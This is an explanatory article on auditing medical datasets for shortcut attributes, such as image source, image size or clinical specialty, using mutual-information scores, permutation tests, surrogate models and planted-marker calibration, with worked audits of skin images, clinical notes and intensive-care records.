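However, pooling the predictions can bring back the false alarm. In the windowless clinic, a surrogate trained on malignant lesions finds no sign of the appointment time, but it can still be right 80% of the time by answering "morning" for every image. The surrogate for benign lesions does equally well by always answering "afternoon". When pooled, their answers are identical to those of the surrogate that recognised cancer, and the mutual information is again 0.28 bits. Training that gives each attribute value equal weight,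 as Drenkow and colleagues did for the clinical notes, reduces the benefit of guessing the most common value, but the surrogates could still favour different values by chance. It is safer to measure mutual information within each label and then average the results, which combines separate surrogates with the 2023 formula.

Conditioning on a coarse label can also leave differences in diagnosis that reveal the attribute. If most of one clinic's cancers are melanomas and most of another's are basal cell carcinomas, a surrogate can tell the clinics apart by the type of cancer, even among malignant lesions photographed with identical cameras. Conditioning on the exact diagnosis would prevent this but make the groups smaller. For labels on a continuous scale, Drenkow and colleagues call for bins that are "sufficiently granular", though finer bins also make the groups smaller.

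### Distinguishing a faint trace from chance

Chance affects detectability scores as it does utility scores, so Pavlak and colleagues judge small ones with a permutation test.

For a label with two values, the auditor leaves the surrogate's predictions unchanged and shuffles the true attribute values among images with the same label. In the windowless clinic, the auditor would shuffle "morning" and "afternoon" among the malignant lesions, and separately among the benign ones. Each group keeps the same number of morning appointments, but any remaining link between the predicted and true times is now due to chance. The auditor then recalculates the conditional mutual information and repeats the process many times (1,000 in the 2023 paper).

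*Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables* (2023) describes the usual way to calculate a p-value from these results, as the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. If 12 of 1,000 do, p is 0.012. Pavlak and colleagues instead report the percentile of the real score among the shuffled scores, and treat an attribute as detectable when that percentile is above 95.

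The shuffling has to stay within each label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if two variables are unrelated among cases that share the same value of a third, shuffling one of them among those cases validly simulates chance. Shuffling across the whole dataset would also break the link between the attribute and the diagnosis, making the comparison unfair.

Continuous labels make this harder, because few patients share exactly the same blood pressure. Pavlak and colleagues took their test from Runge's *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017), which exchanges values among nearby samples. How close the samples must be depends on assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) derives a limit on the power of any valid test when exact matches are rare, and proves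 that local shuffling is valid only for distributions that vary smoothly. An audit of malignant and benign images avoids this difficulty because thousands of images share each label.

An attribute that passes the test is probably detectable, but passing does not show how much the attribute matters. With enough images, even a very faint trace will pass. Every attribute that Pavlak and colleagues examined in HAM10000 passed, so they needed the size of the scores to rank them. When many attributes are tested, some will also pass by chance. At a 95% cutoff, an audit of 40 undetectable attributes would flag about two. The preprint reports bootstrap confidence intervals but no permutation tests.

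### Invisible and nearly invisible artifacts

To test whether conditioning removes the false alarm in practice, Pavlak and colleagues left the skin images unchanged and randomly labeled them "artifact" or "no artifact", with varying degrees of correlation with malignancy. Surrogates trained to predict these labels scored well above chance once the correlation was reasonably strong, so AUC alone would have suggested that the artifact was visible. The conditional mutual information correctly indicated that it was not, with confidence intervals that included zero at every level of correlation.

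They also checked whether conditioning hid artifacts that were really there, since a method that never flagged anything would pass that test too. They added Gaussian noise, random speckle whose strength is set by its standard deviation σ, to images chosen without regard to the diagnosis. Recognising cancer therefore could not help a surrogate detect the noise, so its AUC was a fair measure of whether the noise was detectable.

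| Noise (σ) | AUC | Conditional mutual information, adjusted | Percentile among shuffled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.050 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | about 0 | 8.9 |
| 0 (no noise) | 0.52 | about 0 | 59.5 |

The researchers judged σ = 0.05 to be about the faintest noise a person could see, and the surrogate detected it perfectly. At 0.01, the surrogate detected the noise weakly, but the permutation test still identified it. At 0.001, the results were no better than with no noise.

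In the row for 0.01, an adjusted value of only 0.05 goes with an AUC of 0.71. Mutual information rises slowly at first, so for an evenly split attribute, a surrogate that is right 65% of the time provides only 0.07 bits. An auditor who treats every detectability below 0.1 as zero would miss signals that a task model might use.

In a further experiment, the team tried 36 combinations of planted artifacts and degrees of correlation with malignancy. The permutation test detected 32. The four misses all involved JPEG compression at quality 90, which discards a little fine detail. These misses appear to have been harmless, since reversing the link between artifact and diagnosis changed the task models' AUC by only 0.0003 on average.

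The conditional formula performed well in these tests, but they used only one collection of images. Drenkow and colleagues do not report repeating the invisible-artifact test with separate surrogates and pooled predictions. That test would be the most informative check on the pooled version, because pooling can mislead when an artifact is correlated with the label but absent from the images.

### Choosing the surrogate

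A high score shows that some model could infer the attribute, provided the auditor has dealt with the false alarms above. A low score doesn't rule that out, because the eventual task model may be stronger than the surrogate and detect an attribute that the surrogate missed.

For skin images, both versions of the method use ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. In the preprint, Drenkow and colleagues start with a copy trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and train it for ten more passes through the data. They consider it powerful enough for the purpose, while larger networks are more prone to memorising their training images or training unstably. Their task model is a more powerful network, a Swin Transformer, which they use to check that the detectability results carry over to other designs.

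Data preparation matters as much as the choice of network. Drenkow and colleagues shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels. A task model later trained at a higher resolution could pick up fine sensor noise that the shrinking removed. They also flip images horizontally and vertically while training the surrogate, a common way of adding variety. This would make it hard to detect an attribute that depends on left and right, such as which corner of the image holds a hospital's stamp. An audit is most convincing when the surrogate's data is prepared in the same way as the task model's.

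For clinical notes, the surrogate is BERT, a language model that the team trained further on short passages. Each contains a keyword, such as "claims" or "refused", with ten words on either side. The scores apply to passages of that length, and a model that read the whole note would have more chances to infer a patient's sex or the department.

In the intensive-care audit, the researchers compared six kinds of surrogate: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, naive Bayes, XGBoost and a neural network called FT-Transformer. Detectability varied somewhat between them, and a model that was better at predicting deaths was not always better at finding attributes. The researchers suggest using a small group of models of varying complexity. It makes sense for an auditor worried about missing a shortcut to examine the highest score first, though luck will inflate the best of six scores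 a little. Some attributes in tables are easy to detect. For instance, a missing temperature appears in the input as a negative placeholder, which even a simple model can find.

An auditor can also test the surrogate before trusting it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of COVID-19 chest X-rays, certified its shortcut detectors before applying them to real datasets. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases in one public dataset, COVIDx, and none in three others that medical professionals had curated. The certification makes those three negative results more believable. In a G-AUDIT, an auditor could do the equivalent by planting an artifact of known strength, such as noise at σ = 0.01, and confirming that the surrogate finds it.

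### SPLIT, a test of the finished model

Drenkow and colleagues compare their detectability scores with SPLIT, an existing test of whether a trained task model's internal features encode an attribute. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called internal features, which its final layer combines into a diagnosis. To run SPLIT, the auditor replaces the final layer with a new one that has random settings, freezes the rest of the network, and trains only the new layer to predict the attribute. If the new layer predicts the attribute better than chance on held-out data, the frozen features contain some information about it.

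A G-AUDIT surrogate can adjust every layer to detect the attribute, so its score estimates what a model could extract from the data. Pavlak and colleagues describe such direct prediction as a strong upper bound on detectability, although a better network might always raise it. SPLIT instead estimates what one model extracted while learning to diagnose. It requires a finished task model, and the auditor has to repeat it for each new one.

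Correlations in the training data also affect what a task model encodes. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* examined models that detect effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average. The researchers widened the gap to 11.2 years by preferentially dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. Models trained on the altered data encoded age more strongly. A SPLIT result can therefore reflect an attribute's utility as well as its visibility, whereas G-AUDIT tries to measure the two separately.

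Neither test proves that a model relies on an attribute for its diagnosis. Drenkow and colleagues point out that a task model may encode an attribute because it is relevant to the task, even when the dataset is balanced. Age is a likely example. Tests on internal features can also produce false positives. *SHORTKIT-ML* benchmarked 12 detection methods on synthetic data, and three of them flagged a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false positives but missed weak shortcuts, since only five methods flagged the smallest effect tested.

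### Computing cost

Measuring detectability requires training a model for every combination of attribute, fold and kind of surrogate, and for each label value too if the auditor trains separate surrogates. An audit of skin images might have seven attributes, three folds and two label values, which would require 42 networks. An intensive-care audit with 40 attributes, three folds and six kinds of surrogate needs 720 models, although most are small enough to train quickly. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation will need more attention as datasets and lists of attributes grow.

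The permutation test adds little computation, since the auditor shuffles recorded values and does not retrain any model. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), nearest-neighbor tests require substantially more computation than tests based on correlations or tables of counts. An audit with categorical attributes and labels can use tables of counts.

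An auditor can save the most work by calculating utility first. Pavlak and colleagues describe testing detectability only for attributes that have some relationship with the label. In the windowless clinic, the auditor would still have to test appointment time, which has high utility, but could skip attributes that provide no information about the diagnosis. The auditor should keep any attribute that might matter in combination with another.

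Drenkow and colleagues also note that a team needs only one audit for each dataset and task, however many task models it later trains. They say the team can reuse the original attribute predictions for a new task on the same data and recalculate the scores with the new labels. This works if the surrogates were trained on all the data together. If they were trained separately on malignant and benign lesions, a new label that divides the patients differently would require new surrogates.

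## Estimating how much accuracy a shortcut could cost

After measuring utility and detectability, the auditor plots each attribute on a chart with one score on each axis. The appointment time in the windowless clinic, for example, has high utility and low detectability. An attribute with high detectability and low utility is easy to detect in the images but does little to help predict this label. It could still become a shortcut if a developer later uses the same images to predict a different diagnosis. Attributes that score high on both axes are the ones to investigate first.

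Some attributes that score high on both axes will be harmless. An attribute with a real medical connection to the disease can score high because it predicts the label and leaves a trace in the image. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to people with medical knowledge to separate reasonable features from flaws in the dataset.

In HAM10000, the clinic that supplied the image scored higher on both axes of the chart than any other attribute of concern, so Pavlak and colleagues could rank it first without deciding which axis mattered more. When one attribute has more utility and another has more detectability, the chart doesn't give a clear order, and the auditor has to weigh the two measures. The 2023 experiments described below suggest ranking by utility first, then using detectability to separate attributes with similar utility.

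### Why no fixed score is safe

An auditor cannot safely ignore attributes with a utility below a cut-off such as 0.1. Low utility scores are as misleading as low detectability scores, because mutual information rises slowly at first.

As an illustration, take a label split evenly between malignant and benign, and a marker that is either present or absent. The marker "agrees" with the label when it is present on a malignant image or absent from a benign one. If it agrees in a share p of each group, its normalised utility is

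1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a label split in the proportions p and 1 − p.

Agreement of 90% gives a utility of about 0.53, 75% gives 0.19 and 60% gives 0.03. Near 50%, utility grows with the square of the excess over chance, so 55% agreement has about a quarter of the utility of 60%. A utility of 0.052 corresponds to agreement of about 63%, so someone who looked only at the marker would be right on 63 images out of 100 instead of 50. That makes the marker a useful clue for a model when the skin is ambiguous.

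How much harm that clue can do depends on how hard the diagnosis is. The next table shows calculations for an idealised model, not experimental results. It assumes that the evidence from the skin follows two bell curves of equal width, one for malignant lesions and one for benign. It also assumes that the model gives the marker exactly the weight justified by the training data, where the marker agrees with the label 63% of the time. In the last column, the marker is reversed, so that every benign image has it and no malignant image does.

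| AUC from the skin alone | AUC with the marker as in training | AUC with the marker reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

At the same utility, about 0.05, AUC falls by 0.02 on the easy task and by 0.43 on the hard one. The marker often decides the ranking when the skin gives weak evidence, but rarely changes it when that evidence is strong. Any utility cut-off strict enough for the hard task would therefore raise needless alarms on the easy one.

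For the same reason, a score of 0.05 in a collection of skin images can't be compared directly with a score of 0.05 in a set of hospital records. The score also depends on how common each label is. Suppose only 10% of patients have the disease and the marker still agrees with the label in 90% of each group. Its mutual information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21. After normalisation, the score lies between 0.31 and 0.45, depending on the upper limit the auditor chose. Plain agreement is no better as a common scale because, like accuracy, it misleads when one value is much more common than the other.

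Detectability also depends on the surrogate, the preparation of the data, the number of categories and whether the auditor conditioned on the label. Scores from a ResNet18 trained on photographs and a decision tree trained on laboratory values therefore can't be usefully compared. Drenkow and colleagues accept that the scores are hard to compare across datasets and that even a ranking within one dataset cannot be translated directly into a loss of AUC. They offer an optional extra step that measures how a shortcut of known strength affects a model trained on the same data.

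### Calibrating with a planted marker

To estimate how much accuracy a model could lose by relying on a shortcut, the auditor adds an artificial marker to the data and controls it completely. Reversing a real attribute is rarely possible. For example, the auditor can't go back and photograph the same mole with the other clinic's camera.

The marker has to be one that any model can detect. Drenkow and colleagues suggest a visible watermark in a fixed position for photographs, a single added token (a word or word fragment that the model processes as a unit) for text, and an added column for tables. Checking that the marker survives data preparation makes sense, since cropping could remove a watermark near the edge of an image.

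The auditor first sets the marker to 1 for every malignant sample and 0 for every benign one, so agreement is perfect and the marker's normalised utility is 1.0. To weaken the link, the auditor switches the values of randomly chosen samples. Switching 10% leaves 90% agreement, and switching 25% leaves 75%. The auditor must switch fewer than half, because at half the marker carries no information, and beyond that a value of 1 becomes associated with benign samples.

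The preprint's wording could mislead a team that tries to reproduce this step. In its formal description, the auditor adds the visible watermark to the samples whose values were switched. Taken literally, this would put the watermark on a random selection of images, unrelated to the diagnosis. The procedure makes sense if the watermark goes on every sample whose marker value is 1.

For each level of agreement, the auditor trains a task model in the usual way and tests it twice. In the ordinary test, the marker agrees with the label as often as it did in training. The counterfactual test uses the same photographs, but every benign image carries the marker and no malignant image does. A model that learned to treat the marker as a sign of cancer will score the benign lesions higher and the malignant ones lower than in the ordinary test.

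Both tests use the same lesions, so a difference in AUC can't be due to one set being harder to diagnose. The chest-drain comparison in ChestX-ray14 didn't rule out that explanation.

Drenkow and colleagues plot AUC against the marker's utility, with one curve for the ordinary test and another for the counterfactual test. They draw a vertical line at each real attribute's utility, and the gap between the curves there is the estimated worst-case loss for that attribute.

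The idealised model gives an idea of the shape. Here the skin alone would give an AUC of 0.90, and the agreement varies.

| Agreement in training | Utility | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, counterfactual test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

For a real attribute with a utility of 0.19, the auditor would estimate a possible loss of about 0.27. The ordinary AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.93 only because the marker helps, so 0.03 of that loss is accuracy the model never really had, and the reversal causes the rest. A developer who saw only the ordinary test would conclude that the models were improving as they relied more on the marker.

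The estimate uses an attribute's utility but ignores its measured detectability. Appointment time in the windowless clinic would get an alarming estimate even though no model could detect it. The auditor therefore has to check both axes of the first chart before taking the estimate seriously. There is also no rule for reducing the estimated loss when an attribute is only partly detectable.

Calibration adds computation to the audit, because each point on the curves requires fully training a task model. Six levels of agreement with three folds each would require 18 models. But the same pair of curves can be used for every attribute in the dataset, as long as the label and the task model stay the same.

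### What happened in the 2023 experiments

Pavlak and colleagues had already tried the central idea on HAM10000. They compressed 1,000 images at JPEG quality 30, an artifact they were certain a model could detect and much heavier compression than the quality 90 that the permutation test missed. Across successive versions of the dataset, they made the compressed images increasingly likely to be malignant. They then tested the task models on a counterfactual set in which every benign image was compressed and no malignant image was.

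As utility rose, the AUC on this set fell quickly and dropped below 0.5, which means that the models ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not. This is strong evidence that the models were using the compression. Compression also blurs the benign lesions, which might make them harder to diagnose, but lost detail alone should pull the AUC towards 0.5, not below it. In the idealised model above, the AUC falls below 0.5 once agreement exceeds about 84%, at a utility of roughly 0.36, because the marker then usually affects the ranking more than the skin does.

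That experiment varied utility but kept the artifact obvious. The next experiment varied both utility and how obvious the artifact was, using the 36 combinations of artifact and bias mentioned earlier. For each combination, the researchers compared the AUC on a test set with the same proportions as the training data to the AUC on the reversed set. The drop in AUC was larger when utility was higher, and they concluded that utility is a useful first measure of an attribute's risk.

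They then tested whether detectability helps predict AUC loss once utility is known. At each of five levels of utility above zero, they ranked the artifacts by detectability and by AUC loss, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The five values were 0.800, 0.745, 0.786, 0.786 and 0.716, all statistically significant. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.716 means that the more detectable artifact caused the larger loss in about 86% of pairs, and a τ of 0.800 means 90%.

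These results provide good evidence for using the two scores to decide what to investigate first. They are weaker evidence of how much accuracy a shortcut could take away, because Kendall's τ uses only the order of the results. An artifact that is twice as detectable may not reduce accuracy twice as much. The experiments also used one image collection, one task model design and artifacts that the researchers had planted, so they don't establish how well the ranking works for hospital notes or intensive-care records.

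### Is it really an upper bound?

Drenkow and colleagues call the estimate an "approximate upper bound on risk" because the planted marker is fully detectable, so only its utility varies along the curve. A real attribute with the same utility is usually harder to detect and should reduce accuracy less. The test is also severe, because the marker misleads the model on every sample in the counterfactual set.

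Few hospitals will see a reversal this extreme. In Unberath's smartphone example, also reported by ICT&health, the cue disappears but does not reverse. If the marker is absent from every image, every score shifts by the same amount and the model ranks images by the skin alone. The idealised model trained at 90% agreement would then fall from 0.97 to 0.90, compared with 0.33 on the reversed set. Real models may do worse than 0.90, because a network that finds an easy cue early in training may never learn the subtler signs of disease. Even so, the counterfactual result is better read as a stress test than as a forecast. Something close to a reversal could happen if the cancer clinic and the general practice each bought the other's camera model.

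The estimate can also be too low. It is measured on particular trained models and is not a mathematical limit, so a different model might rely more heavily on the same cue. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* reports a related simulation in which a logistic regression, the simpler and more interpretable model, showed a gender bias of +0.256 on EOD, a measure of unequal error rates between groups. A random forest showed +0.055, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study measured fairness rather than loss of AUC, but its results are a reason to repeat the calibration with the type of model the developer intends to use. A few repetitions with different random starting points would also show how much the curve varies by chance.

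Several shortcuts can act together, but the calibration inserts only one. Dartmouth Health says that when its researchers tried to remove the misleading cues from their knee X-ray models, the models learned other hidden patterns, so one dataset can contain several usable shortcuts. In the idealised model, a single marker with 63% agreement lowers the counterfactual AUC from 0.90 to 0.81. Two such markers, with errors unrelated to each other, lower it to 0.67 when both reverse, a loss of 0.23, which is more than twice the 0.09 for one marker. The problem is worse for the clinic and camera in the earlier example, because each has zero utility by itself and would get an estimated loss of zero.

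The bound can also be too low for attributes with many categories, which is less obvious. In the earlier example with 20 cameras, the camera determined every diagnosis, but its normalised utility was only 0.36 or 0.22 under two of the accepted upper limits. On the calibration curve for a two-valued marker, those scores correspond to agreement of about 84% or 77%, so the auditor would read off the loss for an imperfect cue even though the camera is a perfect one. Plotting the curve against raw mutual information in bits would avoid this error, as long as each category has enough samples to keep chance differences small.

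Rare cues are probably the most serious exception. The planted marker is wrong equally often in both directions, so the model learns to give it moderate weight. In the earlier example, the ink mark appeared on 10 of 1,000 images, all malignant, and had a mutual information of 0.013 bits. A planted marker with that utility would agree with a balanced label only about 57% of the time, and reversing the marker would lower the idealised model's AUC by just a few hundredths. But a model that learned the ink cue could treat it as near-proof of cancer. If ink then appeared on every benign lesion and no malignant one, the AUC could fall almost to zero. Ten examples may be too few for a network to learn from. An auditor can test this by planting a marker on 1% of the images, all malignant, instead of reading the loss from the standard curve.

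## Three audits: skin images, clinical notes and intensive-care records

Drenkow and colleagues tried G-AUDIT on one dataset each of images, text and tables. The figures here come from the June 2025 preprint. The Jerusalem Post, describing the published version in August 2026, names the same top-ranked attributes for the images and the text, so those findings do not appear to have changed.

| | Skin images | Clinical notes | Intensive-care records |
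|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 25,331 images (ISIC 2019) | 5,201 passages (Johns Hopkins) | 34,386 patient records (MIMIC-III) |
| Label | Malignant or benign | Stigmatizing or not, in three tasks | Died or survived |
| Attributes scored | 7 | 3 | 40 |
| Surrogate model | ResNet18 | BERT | Six kinds |
| Task model | Swin Transformer | BERT | FT-Transformer |

Only the skin audit comes with a full table of scores. For the other two, the researchers plot the scores and describe the main results.

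### Skin images

The ISIC 2019 images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's annual contest in diagnosing melanoma by computer. The organizers combined several older collections that differ in obvious ways. *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* (2019), an entry in that year's contest, describes three of them. The images in HAM10000 are 600 by 450 pixels, and its curators centered and cropped them around the lesion and corrected the colors of some. The images in a collection from Barcelona are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and many are uncropped. The third collection, MSK, has images of various sizes.

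The F1 columns in the next table show how well a model predicted each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Detection F1" is for the G-AUDIT surrogates, and "SPLIT F1" is for the test that freezes a finished task model and trains only a new final layer.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | SPLIT F1 | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.981 | 0.952 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.948 | 0.918 |
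| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.583 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.334 | 0.292 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.624 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.768 | 0.736 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.632 | 0.538 |

Year, height and width score highest on both measures, and their utilities are almost equal, though none of them has anything to do with skin. The most likely explanation is that all three indicate which collection an image came from. Cancer is more common in some collections than in others, so knowing the source helps to predict the label. An auditor should therefore treat the three scores as one warning rather than add them together.

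The audit did not score the source itself, which probably carries more information about the diagnosis than any of these stand-ins.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) independently support this reading in *Skin Deep Unlearning*. When they asked ISIC which clinics its images came from, ISIC pointed to a link between an image's dimensions and its origin. Eight image sizes accounted for 98% of the images in the 2017 and 2020 contest data. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used size as a stand-in for the instrument, but warn that this will not work in every dataset and recommend recording the instrument itself.

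Even a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a worst-case loss of about 0.2 AUC in the calibration with a planted marker. The idealised model described earlier loses only 0.10 at the same utility when the skin alone gives an AUC of 0.90. The real networks may have relied on the marker more than its accuracy justified, or been worse than the idealised model at diagnosing from the skin alone.

Missing and unclear details would make this audit hard to reproduce. Drenkow and colleagues excluded images with any missing attribute but do not say how many were left, so they may have audited far fewer than 25,331. They report seven original diagnoses, the same number as in HAM10000, but the contest entry refers to eight main classes. They don't say which diagnoses they counted as malignant. They name race among the attributes but report no score for it.

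### How a resized image can reveal its original size

The surrogates received every image at 224 by 224 pixels, so the original height and width were not directly available, but they still predicted both very well. Drenkow and colleagues conclude that some of the information remains in the images, "either directly or via proxy", but they do not identify the traces. The descriptions of the collections suggest several possible ones.

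Shrinking the images would not remove differences in framing. A lesion that fills a cropped HAM10000 image will still fill it, while a lesion in an uncropped Barcelona image will still be surrounded by skin. The HAM10000 curators' color corrections would also remain.

Squeezing an image into a square can leave another trace. A 600 by 450 image becomes 25% narrower relative to its height, so a round mole turns into an upright oval. The Barcelona images are already square, so moles in them keep their shape. Cropping each image to a square before shrinking it would remove this trace. The preprint mentions cropping in one place and only resizing in another.

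Fine texture may differ too. JPEG files store an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which can leave a faint grid. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels to 224 reduces each block to less than two pixels across, while shrinking one from 450 pixels high to 224 leaves blocks about four pixels high. A network could learn to tell these patterns apart even if a person could not see them.

A task model given the same prepared images would also have access to all of these traces, so standardizing the size of the files does not remove the shortcut.

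### Why F1 and detectability disagree

Detectability and detection F1 treat categories differently, so they can rank attributes differently. Height and width have nearly the same detectability (0.887 and 0.865), but their F1 scores are 0.918 and 0.510. Sex has a higher F1 than width (0.736) but a detectability of only 0.168.

The F1 score for one category, such as a band of image widths, combines the share of the surrogate's predictions of that category that are correct with the share of images in that category that the surrogate identifies. The preprint reports the macro-average, the plain mean of these scores across categories, so a category with ten images counts as much as one with ten thousand. Mutual information gives more weight to common categories.

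An invented example gives scores close to those for width. Of 1,000 images, 490 have one common width, 490 have another, and 10 have each of two rare widths. The surrogate identifies every common width correctly but mistakes each rare width for a different common one. Its F1 is 0.99 for each common width and 0 for each rare one, so the macro-average is 0.495. The mutual information is 1 bit, which normalises to at least 0.88 whichever upper limit the auditor picks. The surrogate is right for 98% of the images, but its macro-averaged F1 is low because the rare widths count as much as the common ones.

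For sex, the two measures agree. If men and women are equally common and the surrogate makes the same share of mistakes on each, an F1 of 0.736 means it is right 73.6% of the time. The corresponding normalised mutual information is 0.17, almost exactly the reported detectability. The F1 looks higher because guessing scores about 0.5 on F1 but zero on mutual information.

Detectability is the better guide to the risk from width, because a model that recognises the common sizes can identify the main sources. F1 is a useful second check when an auditor suspects that a rare category matters.

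### Reading the rest of the skin table

Age has about two-thirds of the utility of year, so the calibration curve would also predict a substantial loss for age. Such a loss is unlikely because age has low detectability.

A surrogate should give a rough idea of the most that a model could detect, but the surrogates fell well short for location on the body. Their detection F1 was 0.288, while SPLIT reached 0.624 by training a single layer on the frozen features of a model built to recognise cancer. SPLIT also did better for the other six attributes, though usually by much less.

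Several things could explain this. The Swin Transformer is a stronger network than ResNet18, and training surrogates separately on malignant and benign images gave each fewer examples. SPLIT could also use signs of the disease to guess where on the body a lesion is, but location has a utility of only 0.012, so that would not have helped much. Whatever the reason, 0.169 probably understates how well a task model can identify a lesion's location.

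Repeated photographs could push the scores the other way. ISIC 2019 contains several images of some lesions, and *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* reports keeping all images of a lesion in the same fold. Drenkow and colleagues do not describe doing this or removing the repeats, so a surrogate may have inferred age or sex by recognising a lesion from its training folds.

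Skin color had a utility of 0.000, so knowing it did not help to predict malignancy in the audited images. This is not evidence that a model will work equally well on all skin colors, because a model trained on too few images of darker skin can perform badly on it even if cancer is equally common in every group. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei describe the ISIC images they used as mostly from white Western patients.

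The detectability of skin color, 0.424, is also hard to interpret. *BCN20000* (2019), the paper that introduced the Barcelona collection, lists only the lesion's location and the patient's age and sex alongside the images. Drenkow and colleagues do not say where their skin-color values came from. If a person or a program judged them from the photographs, the surrogate's success in predicting them from those same photographs is partly circular.

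### The earlier audit of HAM10000, and the ruler

In 2023, Pavlak and colleagues audited 7,387 HAM10000 images, one per lesion. They ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and gentian violet, an ink clinicians use to mark skin. They believed they were the first to document image source as a potential shortcut in this collection, though they cite independent work that also found detectable differences between its parts.

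The two audits overlap because HAM10000 supplies about 40% of ISIC 2019, but they could not have found the same things. All the HAM10000 images in ISIC 2019 have the same height and width, so image size can separate them from the Barcelona images. It cannot separate the two sites within HAM10000, so an auditor with only image size would miss the main concern from 2023.

The results for skin type also differ, from second place in 2023 to no utility in the later audit. The mix of images and the rules for excluding them changed, and the two teams may have obtained their skin-type values differently. Skin type might also have ranked second in 2023 mainly because it was easy to detect. The published results don't show which explanation is right. Because rankings can change like this, each one applies only to the version of the dataset that was audited.

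The example of two clinics and a ruler in ICT&health and The Jerusalem Post almost certainly comes from the 2023 audit, which scored both the source and the presence of a ruler, whereas the ISIC 2019 audit scored neither. In the 2023 audit, the ruler ranked below the clinic as a concern.

An experiment by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei shows that rulers in skin images can seriously impair a model's performance when they are strongly linked with cancer in the training data. They skewed their training data by removing benign images with rulers and repeating malignant ones. They tested the model on 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant, first without rulers and then with a ruler added to the same images. The AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.831. In a similar experiment with ink markings, it fell from 0.990 to 0.902.

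These losses come from exaggerated data, so they do not show how much a model trained on the ordinary images would lose. In this experiment, the ruler made malignant and benign lesions harder to tell apart, whereas in the idealised model a marker on every image raises every score equally and leaves the AUC unchanged. A real network can therefore lose accuracy when a cue is the same for every patient, even without the complete reversal in the counterfactual test.

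### Clinical notes

The second audit concerns the words doctors use about patients. The dataset contains 5,201 passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. Keith Harrigian and Ayah Zirikly, who co-wrote the preprint, had helped build it for an earlier study of stigmatizing language. Each passage surrounds an anchor, a word that might indicate bias. At least two annotators from a team of one research assistant and several physicians independently judged each passage.

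The word alone does not determine the label. "The patient claims to brush their teeth" can suggest that the doctor doubts the patient, while a passage about insurance claims does not. The passages form three separate tasks:

- **Credibility and obstinacy** covers doubt about a patient's account and descriptions of the patient as stubborn. Its anchors include "claims", "insists" and "adamant".
- **Compliance** concerns whether the patient appears to follow medical advice, with anchors such as "refused", "declined" and "adherent".
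- **Appearance and demeanor** covers descriptions of how the patient looks or behaves. Some of its anchors are negative, such as "belligerent", and others are pleasant, such as "delightful" and "well groomed".

For each task, Drenkow and colleagues scored the patient's race and sex and the clinical specialty (internal medicine, surgery, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, or pediatrics). They had expected race to show some utility because earlier research had found stigmatizing language to be more common in the records of some groups than others.

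Specialty had higher utility than race or sex for both compliance and appearance. For credibility, all three attributes had fairly low utility, but sex was more detectable than any attribute in the other tasks. Holding the label fixed made little difference to the detectability scores.

The earlier study provides a check on these results. Its researchers tested whether they could recover each attribute from the internal features of trained task models. The compliance and appearance models probably did not encode race or sex beyond what specialty could explain. Sex in the credibility task was the only demographic attribute the researchers could recover above baseline. G-AUDIT's scores fit both findings, which is encouraging, but the comparison covers only three attributes and uses the same passages.

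The audit suggests that a model is more likely to pick up on the department a note came from than on the patient's race or sex. A model can legitimately use the department to work out what a word means. For example, "compliance" can mean either following advice or how easily the lungs stretch, and knowing the department helps to tell which is meant. But the department becomes a shortcut if the model gives a higher score to every ambiguous passage from a department where stigmatizing language has been common.

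### How performance can differ by race when the model uses specialty

Drenkow and colleagues point out that the results do not rule out unequal performance by race or sex. In this dataset, every OB-GYN patient is female, and about 95% of pediatric patients are Black. A model that does worse on notes from one of these departments will do worse for the group that makes up most or all of that department's patients.

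An invented set of 1,000 passages illustrates this. Of the 200 from pediatrics, 190 are about Black patients and 10 are about white patients. The other 800 come from other departments, with 400 about each group. Stigmatizing language occurs in 20% of pediatric passages and 40% of the others, regardless of race. A model has learned that such language is rarer in pediatrics, so it finds only 50% of the stigmatizing passages there, compared with 80% elsewhere.

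| | Stigmatizing passages | Found by the model | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 198 | 147 | 74% |
| White patients | 162 | 129 | 80% |

The model treats both groups identically within each department, but overall it misses more of the stigmatizing language about Black patients. In this example, specialty provides about 0.022 bits of information about the label and race provides about 0.003 bits, so an audit would rank race well below specialty.

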